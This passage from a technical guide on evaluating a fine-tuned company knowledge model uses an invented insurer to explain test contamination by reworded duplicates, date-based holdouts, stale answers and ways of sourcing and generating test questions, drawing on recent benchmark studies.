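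Shi and colleagues say that shared sources, facts and related questions remain in the training data because the test is meant to measure mastery of the company's existing knowledge. They don't claim that the model would do as well on unseen documents, later periods or other companies, and they state that they had no test set for any of these. The similarity figures don't prove that 458 questions had a duplicate, because questions with nearly the same text can have different answers. At the invented insurer, the answer to "How long does a customer have to report water damage?" is 30 days, while the answer to "How long does a customer have to report a theft?" is 14 days.

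Still, the closeness makes the gain harder to interpret. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on plain passages of text instead of question-answer pairs. It gave acceptable answers to 52% of the 707 questions, about the same as the untrained model, while a model trained on the pairs reached 83%. Question-answer pairs may simply be a better way to teach facts. They also gave the model practice on questions very like those in the test, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. (It also used about 28% more computation for the pairs.)

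The insurer can learn more from its 400 questions by recording how similar each one is to the nearest training question. An overall score of 75% or 80% would hide it if the model answered 90% of the similar questions correctly but only 60% of the others. That gap would mean the model can recall many facts only when employees phrase their questions like the training data.

### Semantic duplicates

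A semantic duplicate is a training item that teaches the answer to a test question in different words. The training data deliberately includes such items for the 400 questions, because the model couldn't learn the facts without them, but any that answer the 120 questions are leaks. Exact matching can't find semantic duplicates. Ordinary filters also perform badly, and the best evidence of how badly comes from public tests.

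Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the published training data of the language model Olmo 3. They covered all of the later-stage data and a 1% sample of the much larger first-stage data, about 260 gigabytes in total. They counted a training item as a duplicate if learning to solve it was enough to solve the test item. They used embeddings to find the closest candidates and had another language model judge a selection of them. Olmo 3's developers had already filtered the data, but every problem in MBPP, a test of short programming tasks, had at least one duplicate, as did 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site.

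Spiesberger and colleagues then ran their confirmed duplicate pairs through the filters that AI companies have described in recent releases and through some standard alternatives. No single filter removed more than 6.5% of the pairs for either test. All of them together removed 11% for CodeForces and 0.6% for MBPP. Most of these filters look for shared strings of words or characters, and a reworded problem may share hardly any. Song, Yan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* that such filters can miss paraphrases, fragments of solutions and synthetic variants.

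A clean audit can miss questions that appear in the fine-tuning data in reworded form. In *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* (2026), for example, a check of fine-tuning data against six public tests found no exact duplicates, and for five of the six, the overlap in sequences of 13 word-pieces was below 1%. Those figures rule out most copying, but they are only weak evidence against rewording.

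Spiesberger and colleagues tested whether semantic duplicates raise scores. They split MuSR, a test of reasoning about long stories, into two halves of 125 questions, fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half, and tested it on both. Accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88% on both halves, including the half with no duplicates in the training data. Reworded duplicates raised accuracy about as much as exact copies.

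They also tried a more realistic proportion of duplicates, mixing four semantic duplicates of each question in one half of the test into 10,000 ordinary training examples. Three models trained on this mixture scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half than the same models trained on clean data. For Olmo 3, part of that gap arose because the model got worse when trained on clean data. The gains also varied across tests. On logic puzzles, semantic duplicates hardly helped, and one version made the model worse.

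Text that was merely similar gave no such benefit. After training on the examples closest to the MuSR questions by embedding, excluding duplicates, accuracy stayed at 65% to 69%. On the logic puzzles it fell from 37% to 23%. The insurer therefore has no reason to delete all its training data about household claims. *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* also distinguishes training on related tasks, which is normal, from training on the test items themselves.

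All of these experiments concerned reasoning and code, so the gains of 10 to 11 points shouldn't be assumed to apply to company facts. A model can apply a way of reasoning learned from one detective story to the next, but learning the deadline for water damage doesn't reveal the excess on a bicycle. Kaplan and colleagues likewise thought learning one of their isolated encyclopedic facts was unlikely to help the model with another. With company facts, a leak will probably affect mainly the question it concerns. The failure of the filters is more likely to carry over, because rewording hides a repeated company rule just as well as a repeated programming task.

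### Finding duplicates step by step

Before training, the insurer runs this check on all its test questions and the 170 candidates for the reserve. The numbers are invented for planning.

1. **Exact match.** A program converts every question to lower case, removes punctuation and extra spaces, and writes amounts and dates in one format, so that "EUR 5,000" and "5.000 €" become the same. It then looks for identical questions in the training pairs.
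2. **Embedding search.** The program computes an embedding for each test question together with its reference answer, does the same for each training pair, and lists the 50 closest pairs for every question. A plain search for the answer's figure or name alongside the subject catches some that the embeddings miss.
3. **Judge model.** A language model reads each close pair and decides whether someone who had learned only the training pair could answer the test question. It also marks pairs on the same subject that give a different answer, since these may teach an outdated or wrong version.
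4. **Human check.** People who know the subject read a sample of the judge model's decisions, including pairs that it passed as harmless.
5. **Decision.** The insurer changes the question, removes the training pair or drops the fact, and records which.

The second step has to search well beyond the nearest neighbour. In Spiesberger and colleagues' search, the closest training item was a duplicate for only 28% of CodeForces problems, although 76% had a duplicate somewhere among the closest hundred items in each part of the data. A fixed similarity cut-off is also risky. Even above 0.8, between 15% and 40% of the pairs that Spiesberger and colleagues sampled were not duplicates. *Optimsyn* (2026) describes a routine that combines shared sequences of five word-pieces with an embedding search at a threshold of 0.85, but the insurer can't reuse that threshold because similarity scores from different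 embedding models aren't comparable. It has to read some pairs from its own data to see where duplicates become rare.

Judge models tend to miss duplicates when one task is only part of the other. Spiesberger and colleagues checked theirs against 190 pairs they had labelled by hand. It recognised at least 96% of the pairs with equivalent tasks and wrongly flagged at most 5.5% of the harmless ones, but it missed 30% of the partial duplicates from CodeForces and 17% of those from MBPP. Such cases are common in company data. For example, a training pair that asks for "all approval limits in household claims" reveals the water damage limit in the middle of a long answer.

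A low error rate can still leave many leaks because there are so many pairs. The 170 candidates with 50 neighbours each make 8,500 pairs. Suppose the judge model flags 500 and passes 8,000, and people find 2 duplicates in a sample of 200 that it passed. That 1% rate implies roughly 80 missed duplicates among the 8,000, enough to spoil a large part of the reserve, so checking a sample isn't enough for the reserve. Someone could instead read the three closest passed pairs for every candidate, a total of 510 pairs, which would take a little over four hours at half a minute each.

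The insurer removes pairs that come from a fact's own source document, because they would teach the model that fact. It had to drop 50 facts that could also be learned from other documents. Exact matching found 4 of them, the embedding search and judge model found 39, and human readers found the last 7.

The insurer should be slower to delete training pairs that overlap with the 400 questions on trained facts. If a pair has the same wording as a test question and is the only one that teaches the fact, deleting it means the model will be marked down for not knowing something it was never taught. The insurer can avoid this by keeping the pair and rewording the test question.

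Comparing a reserved fact with one training pair at a time misses facts that can be inferred from several pairs together, whatever the threshold. Suppose the insurer reserves the fact that trainees may settle water damage claims of up to 5,000 euros. No training pair states this, so the check finds nothing. But one pair teaches that claims handlers may settle water damage claims up to that amount, and another that trainees count as claims handlers. A model that combines the two can answer correctly without guessing or having seen the reserved fact. The reviewer of each reserved fact should therefore identify the other rules it follows from, and drop the fact if the training data contain them all.

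## Holding questions out by date

To protect its 120 reserved facts, the insurer had to search 40,000 training pairs for leaks, and it may have missed some. Facts that arose after the snapshot date are easier to protect, because a document written before a decision usually can't contain it. Questions about these facts form a temporal holdout. Reserving them takes nothing away from training, since the model could not have learned these facts anyway. They also test the model under the conditions in which employees will use it, after the business has changed since training.

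### Four dates to keep apart

The obvious way to build a temporal holdout is to collect every document dated after 30 June 2026 and write questions from it. This goes wrong because the date on a file is often not the date that matters. Suppose the invented insurer raises the excess on glass damage (the part of the loss that the customer pays) from 100 to 150 euros. Four dates affect a question about the new excess:

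| Date | Meaning | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Document date | When someone issued or last edited the document | 15 July 2026, on the signed amendment |
| Effective date | When the rule starts to apply | 1 September 2026 |
| Snapshot date | The date up to which company documents entered the fine-tuning data | 30 June 2026 |
| Training cutoff | Where the general training data of the original model end | January 2026, according to its developer |

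The insurer can't use this question, even though the amendment is dated after the snapshot. The pricing team circulated a draft on 12 May, and that draft is among the 4,000 documents, so the model may have learned the new figure before the rule existed. The effective date also matters, because on 20 August, five weeks after the date of the amendment, the correct excess was still 100 euros.

Late documents also restate old facts. A brochure printed in August may repeat the 30-day deadline for reporting water damage, which has applied since January.

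A file with an early date can also contain later information. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) reports an audit of searches restricted to pages from before a chosen date. For 71% of 393 questions on Google and 81% of 389 on DuckDuckGo, at least one page contained major information from after that date. The causes included updated pages and unreliable date records. The same can happen on an intranet, so the insurer should keep a copy of its 4,000 documents as they stood on 30 June and search that copy to find out what the model could have learned.

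The insurer needs to know when a fact first appeared anywhere in its records, including drafts and emails. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) applies a similar rule to public claims. It treats a source's stated date as a candidate to check and looks for the earliest date on which someone could have verified the claim.

The training cutoff matters for facts that the insurer publishes, such as policy conditions, and for changes in the law. Developers' stated cutoffs are only a rough guide. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) has 200 four-option questions for each month from January 2023 to September 2026, all about financial facts that became public around that month. It uses them to find the month in which a model's accuracy settles at a lower level. For GPT-6 Astra that month was June 2026, although OpenAI gives 30 April as its knowledge cutoff. OpenAI discloses that it collected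 some of the training data as late as August. If the insurer switches to a newer original model, it has to check again whether the published facts in its holdout could have been in that model's training data.

### Sorting 150 candidate questions

The insurer drafts questions from documents issued between 1 July and mid-September 2026. After it drops those whose answers had already appeared in a draft, 150 candidates remain. For each one, a reviewer searches the frozen copy for the subject of the question and sorts the question by what turns up:

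- If the copy contains the same answer, the late document restates an old fact. This applies to 70 questions.
- If it contains a different answer that was correct at the time, the fact has changed. This applies to 50 questions.
- If it contains no answer, the fact is new. This applies to 30 questions.

*EvoWiki* (2025), a test built on changing encyclopedic knowledge, has matching categories called stable, evolved and uncharted. Only the 50 changed and 30 new facts, which make up the insurer's group of 80, belong in its holdout. If the insurer used all 150 questions, and the fine-tuned model answered 56 of the 70 restated ones correctly and guessed 4 of the rest correctly, its 40% score would suggest considerable knowledge of a period its training data doesn't cover.

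Some late facts are too easy to predict. If the insurer's new tariff always starts on 1 January, a model can predict the next start date without having seen it. *LLMLagBench* (2025) rejects questions about scheduled events and those answerable from general knowledge. Li and colleagues use a more general check that the insurer's reviewers can copy. They set the new information aside and ask whether earlier knowledge, a fixed calendar or a long-term trend would be enough to work out the answer.

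### What the model should do with each kind of fact

| Kind of fact | Closed-book | With the current document supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Restated (70) | Give the answer | Give the answer |
| Changed (50) | Abstain, or give the old answer with its date | Give the new answer, even though training taught the old one |
| New (30) | Abstain | Give the answer |

Facts that have changed are the most awkward. Suppose a company gave customers 21 days to send in a repair estimate, then reduced the limit to 14 days on 1 August 2026. If a closed-book model is asked about the limit in September and answers "21 days", its answer is stale, meaning it was once correct but is now false. The answer "It was 21 days in June 2026, and I can't tell whether that has changed" is true and still somewhat useful.

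The model cannot detect which of its facts have changed, so it can avoid stale answers only by adding dates or qualifications to many answers that are still correct. Better training can increase the number of stale answers. If the original model gives the old answer to 5 of the 50 questions and the fine-tuned model gives it to 38, the training successfully taught what was correct in June, but an employee who relies on those 38 answers in September is misinformed. The insurer should therefore report stale answers separately from invented ones. It can reduce stale answers by supplying current documents, whereas invented answers may point to a fault in the training.

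To count stale answers, the insurer has to record the old answer next to the new one, as *ViAdminShift* (2026) does in its questions on Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform. That test also includes administrative units that the reform didn't change. The insurer can likewise use some of its 70 restated facts, outside the 600 questions, to test what stayed the same. If the July circular shortened the deadline for repair estimates but left the one for reporting damage at 30 days, a model trained on the circular should still answer 30 days for reporting damage.

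Models differ widely in how often they decline to answer questions about new facts. In *LLMLagBench*, refusal rates on questions from after a model's cutoff ranged from 13% for Gemma 3-4B to 99% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A high rate can mean that a model is declining many questions it could answer, as GPT-6 Astra did on Li and colleagues' questions from January to September 2026. When "I don't know" was allowed, the model chose it 96% of the time and was right in 98% of the answers it did give. When it had to pick one of the four options, it was right 54% of the time, far above the 25% expected from guessing.

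### Facts that changed before the snapshot

The limit in record 217 rose from 3,000 to 5,000 euros on 1 March 2026, four months before the snapshot date. The fine-tuning data may therefore contain both figures, and the model could recall either. A temporal holdout doesn't cover this case, but *When Facts Change* (Nakshatri, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents evolveQA, a test designed for it.

The researchers started from three public collections of dated announcements: updates to Amazon's cloud service AWS, updates to Microsoft's Azure, and the World Health Organization's reports on disease outbreaks. A language model grouped passages about the same detail of the same product or disease, such as how long a service keeps its data, and wrote a question about each detail that had changed, producing 922 questions. For each model tested, they ignored announcements made after its stated cutoff,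 so the reference answer was the latest one the model could have learned. As a control, they also wrote questions about facts that had not changed.

Twelve models answered the questions. On open questions about the AWS and WHO material, they were 6 to 31 points less accurate for changed facts than for unchanged ones. On the Azure material, the gap was as large as 27 points, though one small model showed none. Between 23% and 54% of the answers to open questions were outdated, and outdated answers were more common than answers that had never been correct.

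The models often seemed to have learned the newer fact too. When a model had given an outdated answer, it picked the current one from a list of options 32% to 45% of the time, depending on the collection. Some of these picks must have been lucky guesses, so the share of facts that the models had learned but failed to recall is probably lower. Giving the models today's date generally didn't help. Naming the product and the exact detail in the prompt raised accuracy by up to 11 points.

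The method is cheap, at about $400 in model fees, but people who checked 100 of the questions found the reference answer correct in only just over 91% of cases. It also relies on the newest announcement being authoritative, which isn't always true of the insurer's documents. The insurer can still mark which of the 400 questions concern rules that changed before 30 June and count how often the model gives the earlier version of the rule.

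### Several versions, each correct for its own period

An old rule can still be the right answer to a question about the past. A claims handler who settled a 4,000-euro water damage claim alone in February 2026 exceeded the limit at the time, although the same settlement would have been allowed in April. An auditor who asks about the February case needs the old limit.

*Time Present and Time Past* (Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can choose the right version of a rule. Its benchmark, TIDE, has 3,050 expert-checked questions on 644 official customs documents that Bangladesh issued between 1969 and 2025. A language model traced each rule through its amendments and wrote questions from the resulting timeline. Some questions are about the duty rate in force on a given date or three years later. Others require the model to put amendments in order, or begin with a statement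 that presents the wrong version as the valid one.

For the free-form answers, three judge models vote on whether each date in the reference answer is right and whether the meaning is right. A program then works out the score:

- If the reference answer contains no date, the score is 1 for the right meaning and 0 otherwise.
- If it contains one date, a wrong or missing date scores 0. The right date scores 0.5, and the right meaning adds another 0.5.
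- If it contains *n* dates and the answer gets *m* of them right, the score is 0.5 × *m*/*n*. The right meaning adds 0.5 only if all the dates are right.

The main accuracy figures count only answers that get full marks. An answer that the limit is "5,000 euros, since January 2026" would score nothing if the amount were right but the date wrong. That is reasonable if the question asked when the limit took effect. The insurer should include a date in the reference answer only when the question asks for one, because otherwise even a plain "5,000 euros" would fail for lack of a date.

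Nine models took the test. Averaged over the eight types of question, GPT-5.2 scored 35.4% closed-book, 57.1% with retrieval and 68.5% when given the documents the question was written from, which was the best score of any model. With the documents, GPT-5.2 scored 59.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68.0% on questions that required working out a date first, such as "three years later".

The models did worst when the prompt included a wrong version. GPT-5.2 detected that the version didn't apply and answered correctly in 26.7% of cases, and the best model, Kimi-K2.5, did so in 27.6%. Even with retrieved clauses placed above the misleading statement, no model exceeded 25.1%. The documents are difficult because they mix Bangla and English and use dates from two calendars, so a model might do better on the insurer's manuals. But the same mistake is likely in any company whose search index still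 contains superseded manuals.

The insurer can test for it with the 50 changed facts. It asks each question three times, once with the current passage, once with the superseded passage, and once with both. Each question needs a date ("On 15 September 2026, how many days does a customer have to send in a repair estimate?") and each passage needs its validity dates, because otherwise the model can't tell whether a passage applies. If the model receives only the superseded passage, it should reply that this version ended on 31 July and that it can't tell what applies now.

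Legal tests offer other types of question. *LexKairos* (2026) includes questions about when a law took effect, which version was in force on a given day, and whether a law was valid on that day. *NitiBench+* (2026), built from Thai court decisions, stores both the current text of the law and the version in force on the date of each decision. An insurer that handles claims under old contracts would also want both versions in its records.

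### Why a lower score on late questions proves little by itself

A model may do much better on early questions than on late ones because the late questions are harder, even if it hasn't memorised the early answers. For example, the changes made in one summer could be mostly exceptions and transitional rules, which are hard to answer questions about regardless of date.

The gap also depends on how the questions are written. Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025), in *Test of Time*, used a language model to write 1,643 multi-step questions from mathematics and physics papers published over 26 months. Eight models scored an average of 2.2 points higher on papers from after their cutoffs than on earlier ones. But when the researchers blanked out words in the abstracts of some of the same papers and asked three of the models to fill them in, accuracy was 0.7 to 2.3 points lower on the later papers.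 They warn that a model may have seen the material even if its accuracy doesn't fall. The insurer should have the same people write its early and late questions by the same method.

It can then use the original model, before fine-tuning, as a control. That model has seen none of the fine-tuning data, so any difference between its early and late scores must have another cause. The control needs questions that the original model can sometimes get right, because a model that scores close to zero on both groups can't show which is harder. The insurer therefore prepares a second version of the questions with four options each. Its invented results are:

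| | Early questions (400) | Late questions (80) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 50% | 40% |
| Fine-tuned model | 80% | 45% |
| Gain | 30 points | 5 points |

The fine-tuned model scores 35 points lower on the late questions than on the early ones. The original model also scores 10 points lower on them, which suggests that they are harder. Fine-tuning explains the remaining 25 points, because it raised the early score by that much more than the late score. This is a good result for the insurer, since fine-tuning was supposed to teach the early facts and could not have taught the late ones. A gain of 20 points on the late questions would be a reason to look for overlooked drafts.

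The comparison can't show whether the model learned the early facts or only the wording of the training pairs. It also assumes that harder questions lower both models' scores by the same number of points, which may not be true. On 80 questions, 5 points is a net difference of only 4 answers. If 12 answers improved and 8 got worse, the true change could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 16.

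Researchers who test commercial models seldom have such a close control. Li and colleagues gave their questions to four older models for comparison. Over the months compared, GPT-6 Astra's accuracy fell by 50.2 points and the older models' accuracy fell by 3.9, so harder questions can hardly explain Astra's fall. Gemini 3.8 Flash fell by only 10.1 points, so harder questions could account for a much larger share of its fall. The older models mostly scored close to the 25% expected from guessing and had little room to fall, so the late questions may have been harder than that 3.9-point fall suggests. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) gives the same questions to two models with different cutoffs, but those models also differ in other ways. The insurer's two models differ only in the fine-tuning, provided that the insurer keeps the exact version of the original. If it rents the model as an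 online service, the provider may change the model without changing its name.

### Few questions and a short life

The 80 questions came from two and a half months of company documents, or about 32 questions a month. Collecting 200 would take more than six months, and by then the insurer would probably want to train a new model. Results for subgroups are less precise because they contain fewer questions. If the model abstains on 24 of the 30 new facts, its abstention rate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 63% to 90%.

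The questions may also depend on one another. If a single tariff reform supplied 35 of the 50 changed facts, the insurer would mostly be testing how the model handles that reform. The insurer can limit how many questions come from any one decision, though this makes the group even smaller.

If the insurer fine-tunes again on documents up to 31 December 2026, the 50 changed and 30 new facts will be in the training data and no longer held out. It will then need a new set of later facts to test the new model. It can move the old questions to the group on trained facts, as long as their wording stays out of the training data and someone has replaced any outdated reference answers. The insurer could avoid this work by leaving the late documents out of training, but employees would then have a model that still gives 21 days for the repair estimate.

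## Choosing and drafting the questions

The invented insurer has decided what to keep out of training for each of its 600 questions, but it still has to choose the questions. Its 4,000 documents contain tens of thousands of facts. If a program picked 400 facts at random, long documents would dominate, and the set might contain twenty questions on parking permits and none on when to refuse a claim.

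### A quota for each kind of question

A sampling table prevents this. It divides the questions by subject, by type and by the cost of a wrong answer, and it sets a quota for each cell before anyone drafts a question. The insurer uses this table for its 400 questions on facts in the fine-tuning data:

| Subject | Cost of an error | Single fact | Rule with a condition or exception | Several passages combined | Total |
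|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | High | 40 | 40 | 20 | 100 |
| Claims | Low | 20 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| Premiums and underwriting | High | 30 | 30 | 10 | 70 |
| Premiums and underwriting | Low | 15 | 10 | 5 | 30 |
| Policy conditions | High | 25 | 35 | 10 | 70 |
| Policy conditions | Low | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Internal procedures | High | 10 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Internal procedures | Low | 20 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
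| Total | | 170 | 150 | 80 | 400 |

The insurer rates the harm from a wrong answer as high if an employee who acted on it could break the law or cost the company or a customer more than 1,000 euros.

High-cost questions make up 260 of the 400, or 65%. Suppose they are only 25% of what employees ask. If the model gets 70% of the high-cost questions and 90% of the others right, it scores 77% on the set, but its accuracy on employees' questions would be about 85% (0.25 × 70 + 0.75 × 90). The insurer should report the two rates separately, because the 70% matters most and neither average shows it.

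The insurer can't use the table to choose the other 200 questions in the same way, because only 120 facts were left after the search for leaks and the 80 late questions depend on what happened to change after June. It can still sort these questions under the same headings to see which subjects they don't cover.

Sun and colleagues also set how many questions of each type to include in their test on an imaginary company. Of their 500 questions, 125 describe the subject indirectly, with few of the document's own words, and 30 contain a qualifier that singles out one of several relevant documents. The insurer should include plenty of indirect questions, since an employee who asks about a burst pipe may not know that the policy calls it "escape of water".

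Single-fact questions are the easiest to draft, so a question set tends to end up with too many of them. *BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) had language models write whole tests with a quota for each category. It generated the questions in batches, counted each category's shortfall after every batch, and requested more questions where needed. If the insurer can't fill a cell because its documents contain few such rules, it should lower the quota rather than add trivia.

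### Questions that the documents cannot answer

The insurer adds 30 questions that none of its documents answers and reports the results separately from those for the 600 main questions. For example, its records policy sets how long to keep letters and invoices from settled claims, but not photographs. If an employee asks how long to keep the photographs, the model should reply that it can't tell, and ideally name the person who can decide.

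Retrieval can supply the answers to the 120 questions on reserved facts, but the model should abstain on these 30 even when it has documents. A model might pass the closed-book test and then invent a retention period for photographs when given the records policy, so the insurer should test it both with and without documents.

If an employee asks about a discount the insurer has never offered, the model should say that no such discount exists instead of abstaining.

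Sun and colleagues included 20 unanswerable questions. A language model wrote them after exploring the document collection with search tools. The insurer needs to run a similar search with several wordings, because the person drafting the question may have overlooked the page on photographs. The question should also be close to subjects the documents cover, because a model can decline a question about the insurer's helicopters without having learned anything about its records.

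### Where the questions come from

| Origin | Realism | Coverage | Cost | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logs of employees' questions | High, including typing errors and missing details | Common questions many times over, rare ones hardly at all | Cheap to collect, slow to clean | Leaves out what people never think to ask or have given up asking |
| Experts | Fairly high, but more carefully worded than real questions | Good on exceptions | High | Favours the experts' own specialities and official terms |
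| Past errors | High | Narrow | Low if the company keeps records | Includes only mistakes that somebody noticed |
| Generation from documents | Low | Can reach every document | Very low | Favours facts stated plainly in one passage |

Having people write the questions is much more expensive than generating them with software. Each question in *GAIA* (2023), a test for general AI assistants, took people about two hours, including writing, two independent checks and any repairs. At that rate, 400 questions would take about 800 hours. *YourBench* (2025), free software that generates question sets from documents, produced sets on seven academic subjects for less than $2 each in model fees. That price excludes human checking, which a company would still have to pay for.

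The insurer takes 120 of its 400 questions from its internal help desk logs, 80 from experts and 40 from past errors, and generates the other 160. The experts concentrate on exceptions, which logs and generated questions both tend to miss. The insurer adds a field to each record for the question's origin, so that it can see whether the model does well only on generated questions.

### Three kinds of questions about one company

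*WixQA* (Cohen, Burg and colleagues, 2025) makes it possible to compare questions of different origins within a single company. Wix sells software for building websites, and all three question sets draw on the same 6,221 help articles.

For the expert-written set, support experts answered 200 questions from real customers. Three other experts voted on each answer, and two senior experts then reviewed the whole set. For the simulated set, a language model condensed customers' conversations with a chatbot into single questions and answers. Experts removed unsuitable answers, and people followed the instructions in the remaining 200 to make sure they worked. For the generated set, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote one question and answer per article. Two experts checked 250 of these pairs and found over 90% of the answers correct and relevant.

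Cohen and colleagues then gave each question to four models, together with the five articles that a search system ranked highest. GPT-4o scored the answers from 0 to 1 against the reference answers. With the better of two search methods, the results were:

| | Expert-written | Simulated | Generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that need more than one article | 27% | 14% | 0% |
| Score for finding the needed information | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.96–0.97 |
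| Score for factual content, range over four models | 0.76–0.85 | 0.66–0.77 | 0.83–0.87 |

Every model did best on the generated questions, which also hid differences between models. Claude 3.7 scored 0.06 higher than Gemini 2.0 Flash on the expert-written set and 0.11 higher on the simulated set, but 0.01 lower on the generated set. A company that used only generated questions would have seen no reason to prefer either model.

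The search, as well as the origin of the questions, may have contributed to the gap. Each generated question depended on a single article, and the search found nearly everything needed to answer it, but it missed about a third of what the simulated questions needed. The insurer's closed-book test involves no search, so the gap there might be smaller.

The real questions are also worded differently from GPT-4o's, which are complete sentences that name the feature and describe the fault. One customer wrote "I cant access my old email address to change my password", mentioned a recovery phone number, and left the support team to work out the question. An employee with a customer on the phone is more likely to write like that customer, so the insurer should leave missing words and typos in the questions it takes from its log if the meaning is still clear.

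Cohen and colleagues' automatic filter dropped simulated questions that the help articles couldn't answer. This suits a test of whether a system gives correct instructions, but it also removes the questions a model should decline to answer. The insurer can move questions like these from its logs to its group of 30.

### Generating questions from documents

*YourBench* provides most of the steps for generating questions. In *pdfQA*, Schimanski, Kolli and colleagues (2026) generated questions from financial reports, research articles, books and sustainability reports, and checked the answers more strictly. The insurer combines the two methods in five steps.

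YourBench converts all files to one text format and splits each document into coherent segments. The drafting model receives one segment plus a summary of the whole document, because it may be unclear from a table alone which product the table describes. Splitting can also separate a rule from its exception. If one section lets customers cancel travel insurance within 14 days and a later section excludes trips that have begun, a model given only the first section will write an incomplete reference answer. Schimanski and colleagues gave their drafting model 5 to 15 paragraphs or tables at a time, chosen because they were close together in the document or similar in meaning.

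The model drafts the question and answer, and it has to cite a passage by copying the exact words that support its answer. The insurer specifies which cell of the sampling table the question is for.

**Checking that the passage supports the answer**

YourBench compares each citation with the source text, allowing for small differences, and drops a question if the average match is 0.85 or lower on a scale from 0 to 1. This catches invented quotations, but a genuine quotation can still fail to support the answer. Schimanski and colleagues therefore used a second model to check whether the answer was correct given the cited material, and then whether it remained correct given similar passages from the same document. They acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee the answer is correct given the whole document. The insurer has to search all 4,000 documents because a circular may contradict a manual,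 and it records any contradictions in its conflict log.

YourBench removes duplicate questions by computing an embedding of each one, grouping those with a similarity above 0.9, and keeping one from each group. It compares only the questions, so it might merge one about the deadline for reporting water damage with one about the deadline for reporting theft, even though the deadlines differ. The insurer should compare the answers as well. YourBench also gives a question more weight if its group was large. The insurer doesn't need this, because its sampling table already sets how much each subject counts, and a fact isn't important just because several models generated questions about it.

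**Questions that make sense only beside the passage need rewriting.** A model given the claims manual may write "What is the limit for handlers?" An employee without the manual can't tell which limit this means, so the reviewer rewrites it as the question in record 217. Schimanski and colleagues' filters reject questions that refer to "the table above" and questions with no definite answer, such as a request to name some of the criteria. The filters removed 58% of the human annotators' questions in nine collections, mainly because the questions referred to one particular text or table, but only 20% of the generated questions. The researchers describe their filters as conservative, so these figures probably overstate the share of bad questions.

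Most questions that pass such checks are good, but experts still have to verify them. For YourBench, 20 trained annotators assessed about 2,000 questions, with three ratings per question, and found about 85% clear, sensible and answerable from the source. In pdfQA, two annotators checked 200 filtered question-answer pairs and found 88% entirely correct. If the insurer's 160 generated questions were of similar quality, about 19 to 24 of them would be flawed.

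Choosing a drafting model involves a compromise between validity and variety. Of the models YourBench compared, o3 mini wrote the highest share of valid questions (96%), but they covered a narrow range and were often routine. Qwen2.5 32B wrote the most varied questions, with somewhat lower validity. The insurer can use several models and rely on its quotas to keep the range wide.

YourBench also tested whether its generated questions rank models in the same order as MMLU, a public test of academic knowledge. The order was identical for average scores, but for individual subjects the correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.38, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. A company that tests one narrow field should expect something closer to the single-subject result, and shouldn't treat the matching order on averages as proof that generated questions can replace the rest of its set.

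### Why a different model should draft the test

The insurer used a language model to make its 40,000 training pairs. If the same model also drafts the test, its mistakes can end up in both. Suppose it misreads "up to and including EUR 5,000" in the manual as "less than 5,000 euros". If that error is in both the training pair and the reference answer, the test will mark the fine-tuned model's false answer as correct and the true answer as wrong.

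If the same drafter writes the training pairs and the test questions, it is likely to choose the same facts and similar wording for both. If it usually skips footnotes, both will leave them out, and the score won't reflect the gap. If it begins every question about deadlines in the same way, the test will partly measure how well the fine-tuned model has learned that phrasing.

Before such pipelines became common, researchers doubted that questions extracted by a model would be a true test of similar models. This was partly why experts wrote all the questions for *NuclearQA* (2023), a test on nuclear science. *BenchBench* offers a way to measure the effect by comparing a model's average score on tests written by models from the same company with its average on tests written by others.

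Cohen and colleagues used GPT-4o to draft the questions in the generated set, answer them and judge the answers. With the better search method, GPT-4o had the highest factual score on that set, but it also came first on the expert-written set and tied for first on the simulated one. So its lead on the generated set isn't evidence that drafting the questions helped it. It may have benefited from judging its own answers on all three sets.

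The insurer should use a model from another company to draft the 160 generated questions. A person should write each reference answer from the source passage without seeing the training pair. A different model may still share some habits with the first, because developers train their models on much of the same public text.

### OfficeQA Pro and answers from memory

Databricks, a data software company, built *OfficeQA Pro* (2026) from US Treasury bulletins covering nearly a century. In the first of two phases, one annotator wrote a question and answer, and a second annotator answered the question from the same pages. If the answers differed, a third annotator reviewed them.

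In the second phase, AI agents answered the questions, and reviewers examined those on which the agents gave conflicting answers. If an agent had made a mistake, the reviewers left the question unchanged. If an agent's answer was equally correct under the current wording, they made the wording more precise. If an agent was right and the reference answer wrong, they corrected the reference answer. The insurer can copy this phase with little staff time, because agents find the suspicious questions. It will miss a question on which the agents and the reference answer share the same mistake.

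Databricks then removed questions that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.1 could answer without the bulletins. The models had memorized a surprising number of old financial statistics. This left 246 questions. Databricks labelled 113 of them easy because agents based on the two models both answered them correctly with access to the documents, and it kept the other 133 for the main test. Newer models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, can answer some of the remaining questions from memory.

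Removing those questions was right for OfficeQA Pro, which tests whether a system can find and use documents. The insurer should label and keep the questions that the original model can answer, because it needs them to compare the model before and after fine-tuning.

### The trap of keeping only what the original model gets wrong

Many test builders make a test harder by removing questions that a chosen model can answer. Schimanski and colleagues kept only questions that GPT-4o-mini failed even when given the whole file. *ELAIPBench* (2025), a test on understanding AI research papers, kept a question only if three models all got it wrong. If the insurer uses its own original model to select questions this way, the comparison of the model before and after fine-tuning becomes misleading.

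Suppose the original model is unsure of all 400 facts and answers each question correctly half the time. On the first run it gets 200 right. The insurer keeps the 200 that it got wrong. If the same model then answers all 400 again, the expected results are:

| Questions | Correct on first run | Correct on second run |
|---|---|---|
| 200 that it failed, which the insurer keeps | 0 | About 100 |
| 200 that it passed, which the insurer discards | 200 | About 100 |
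| All 400 | 200 | About 200 |

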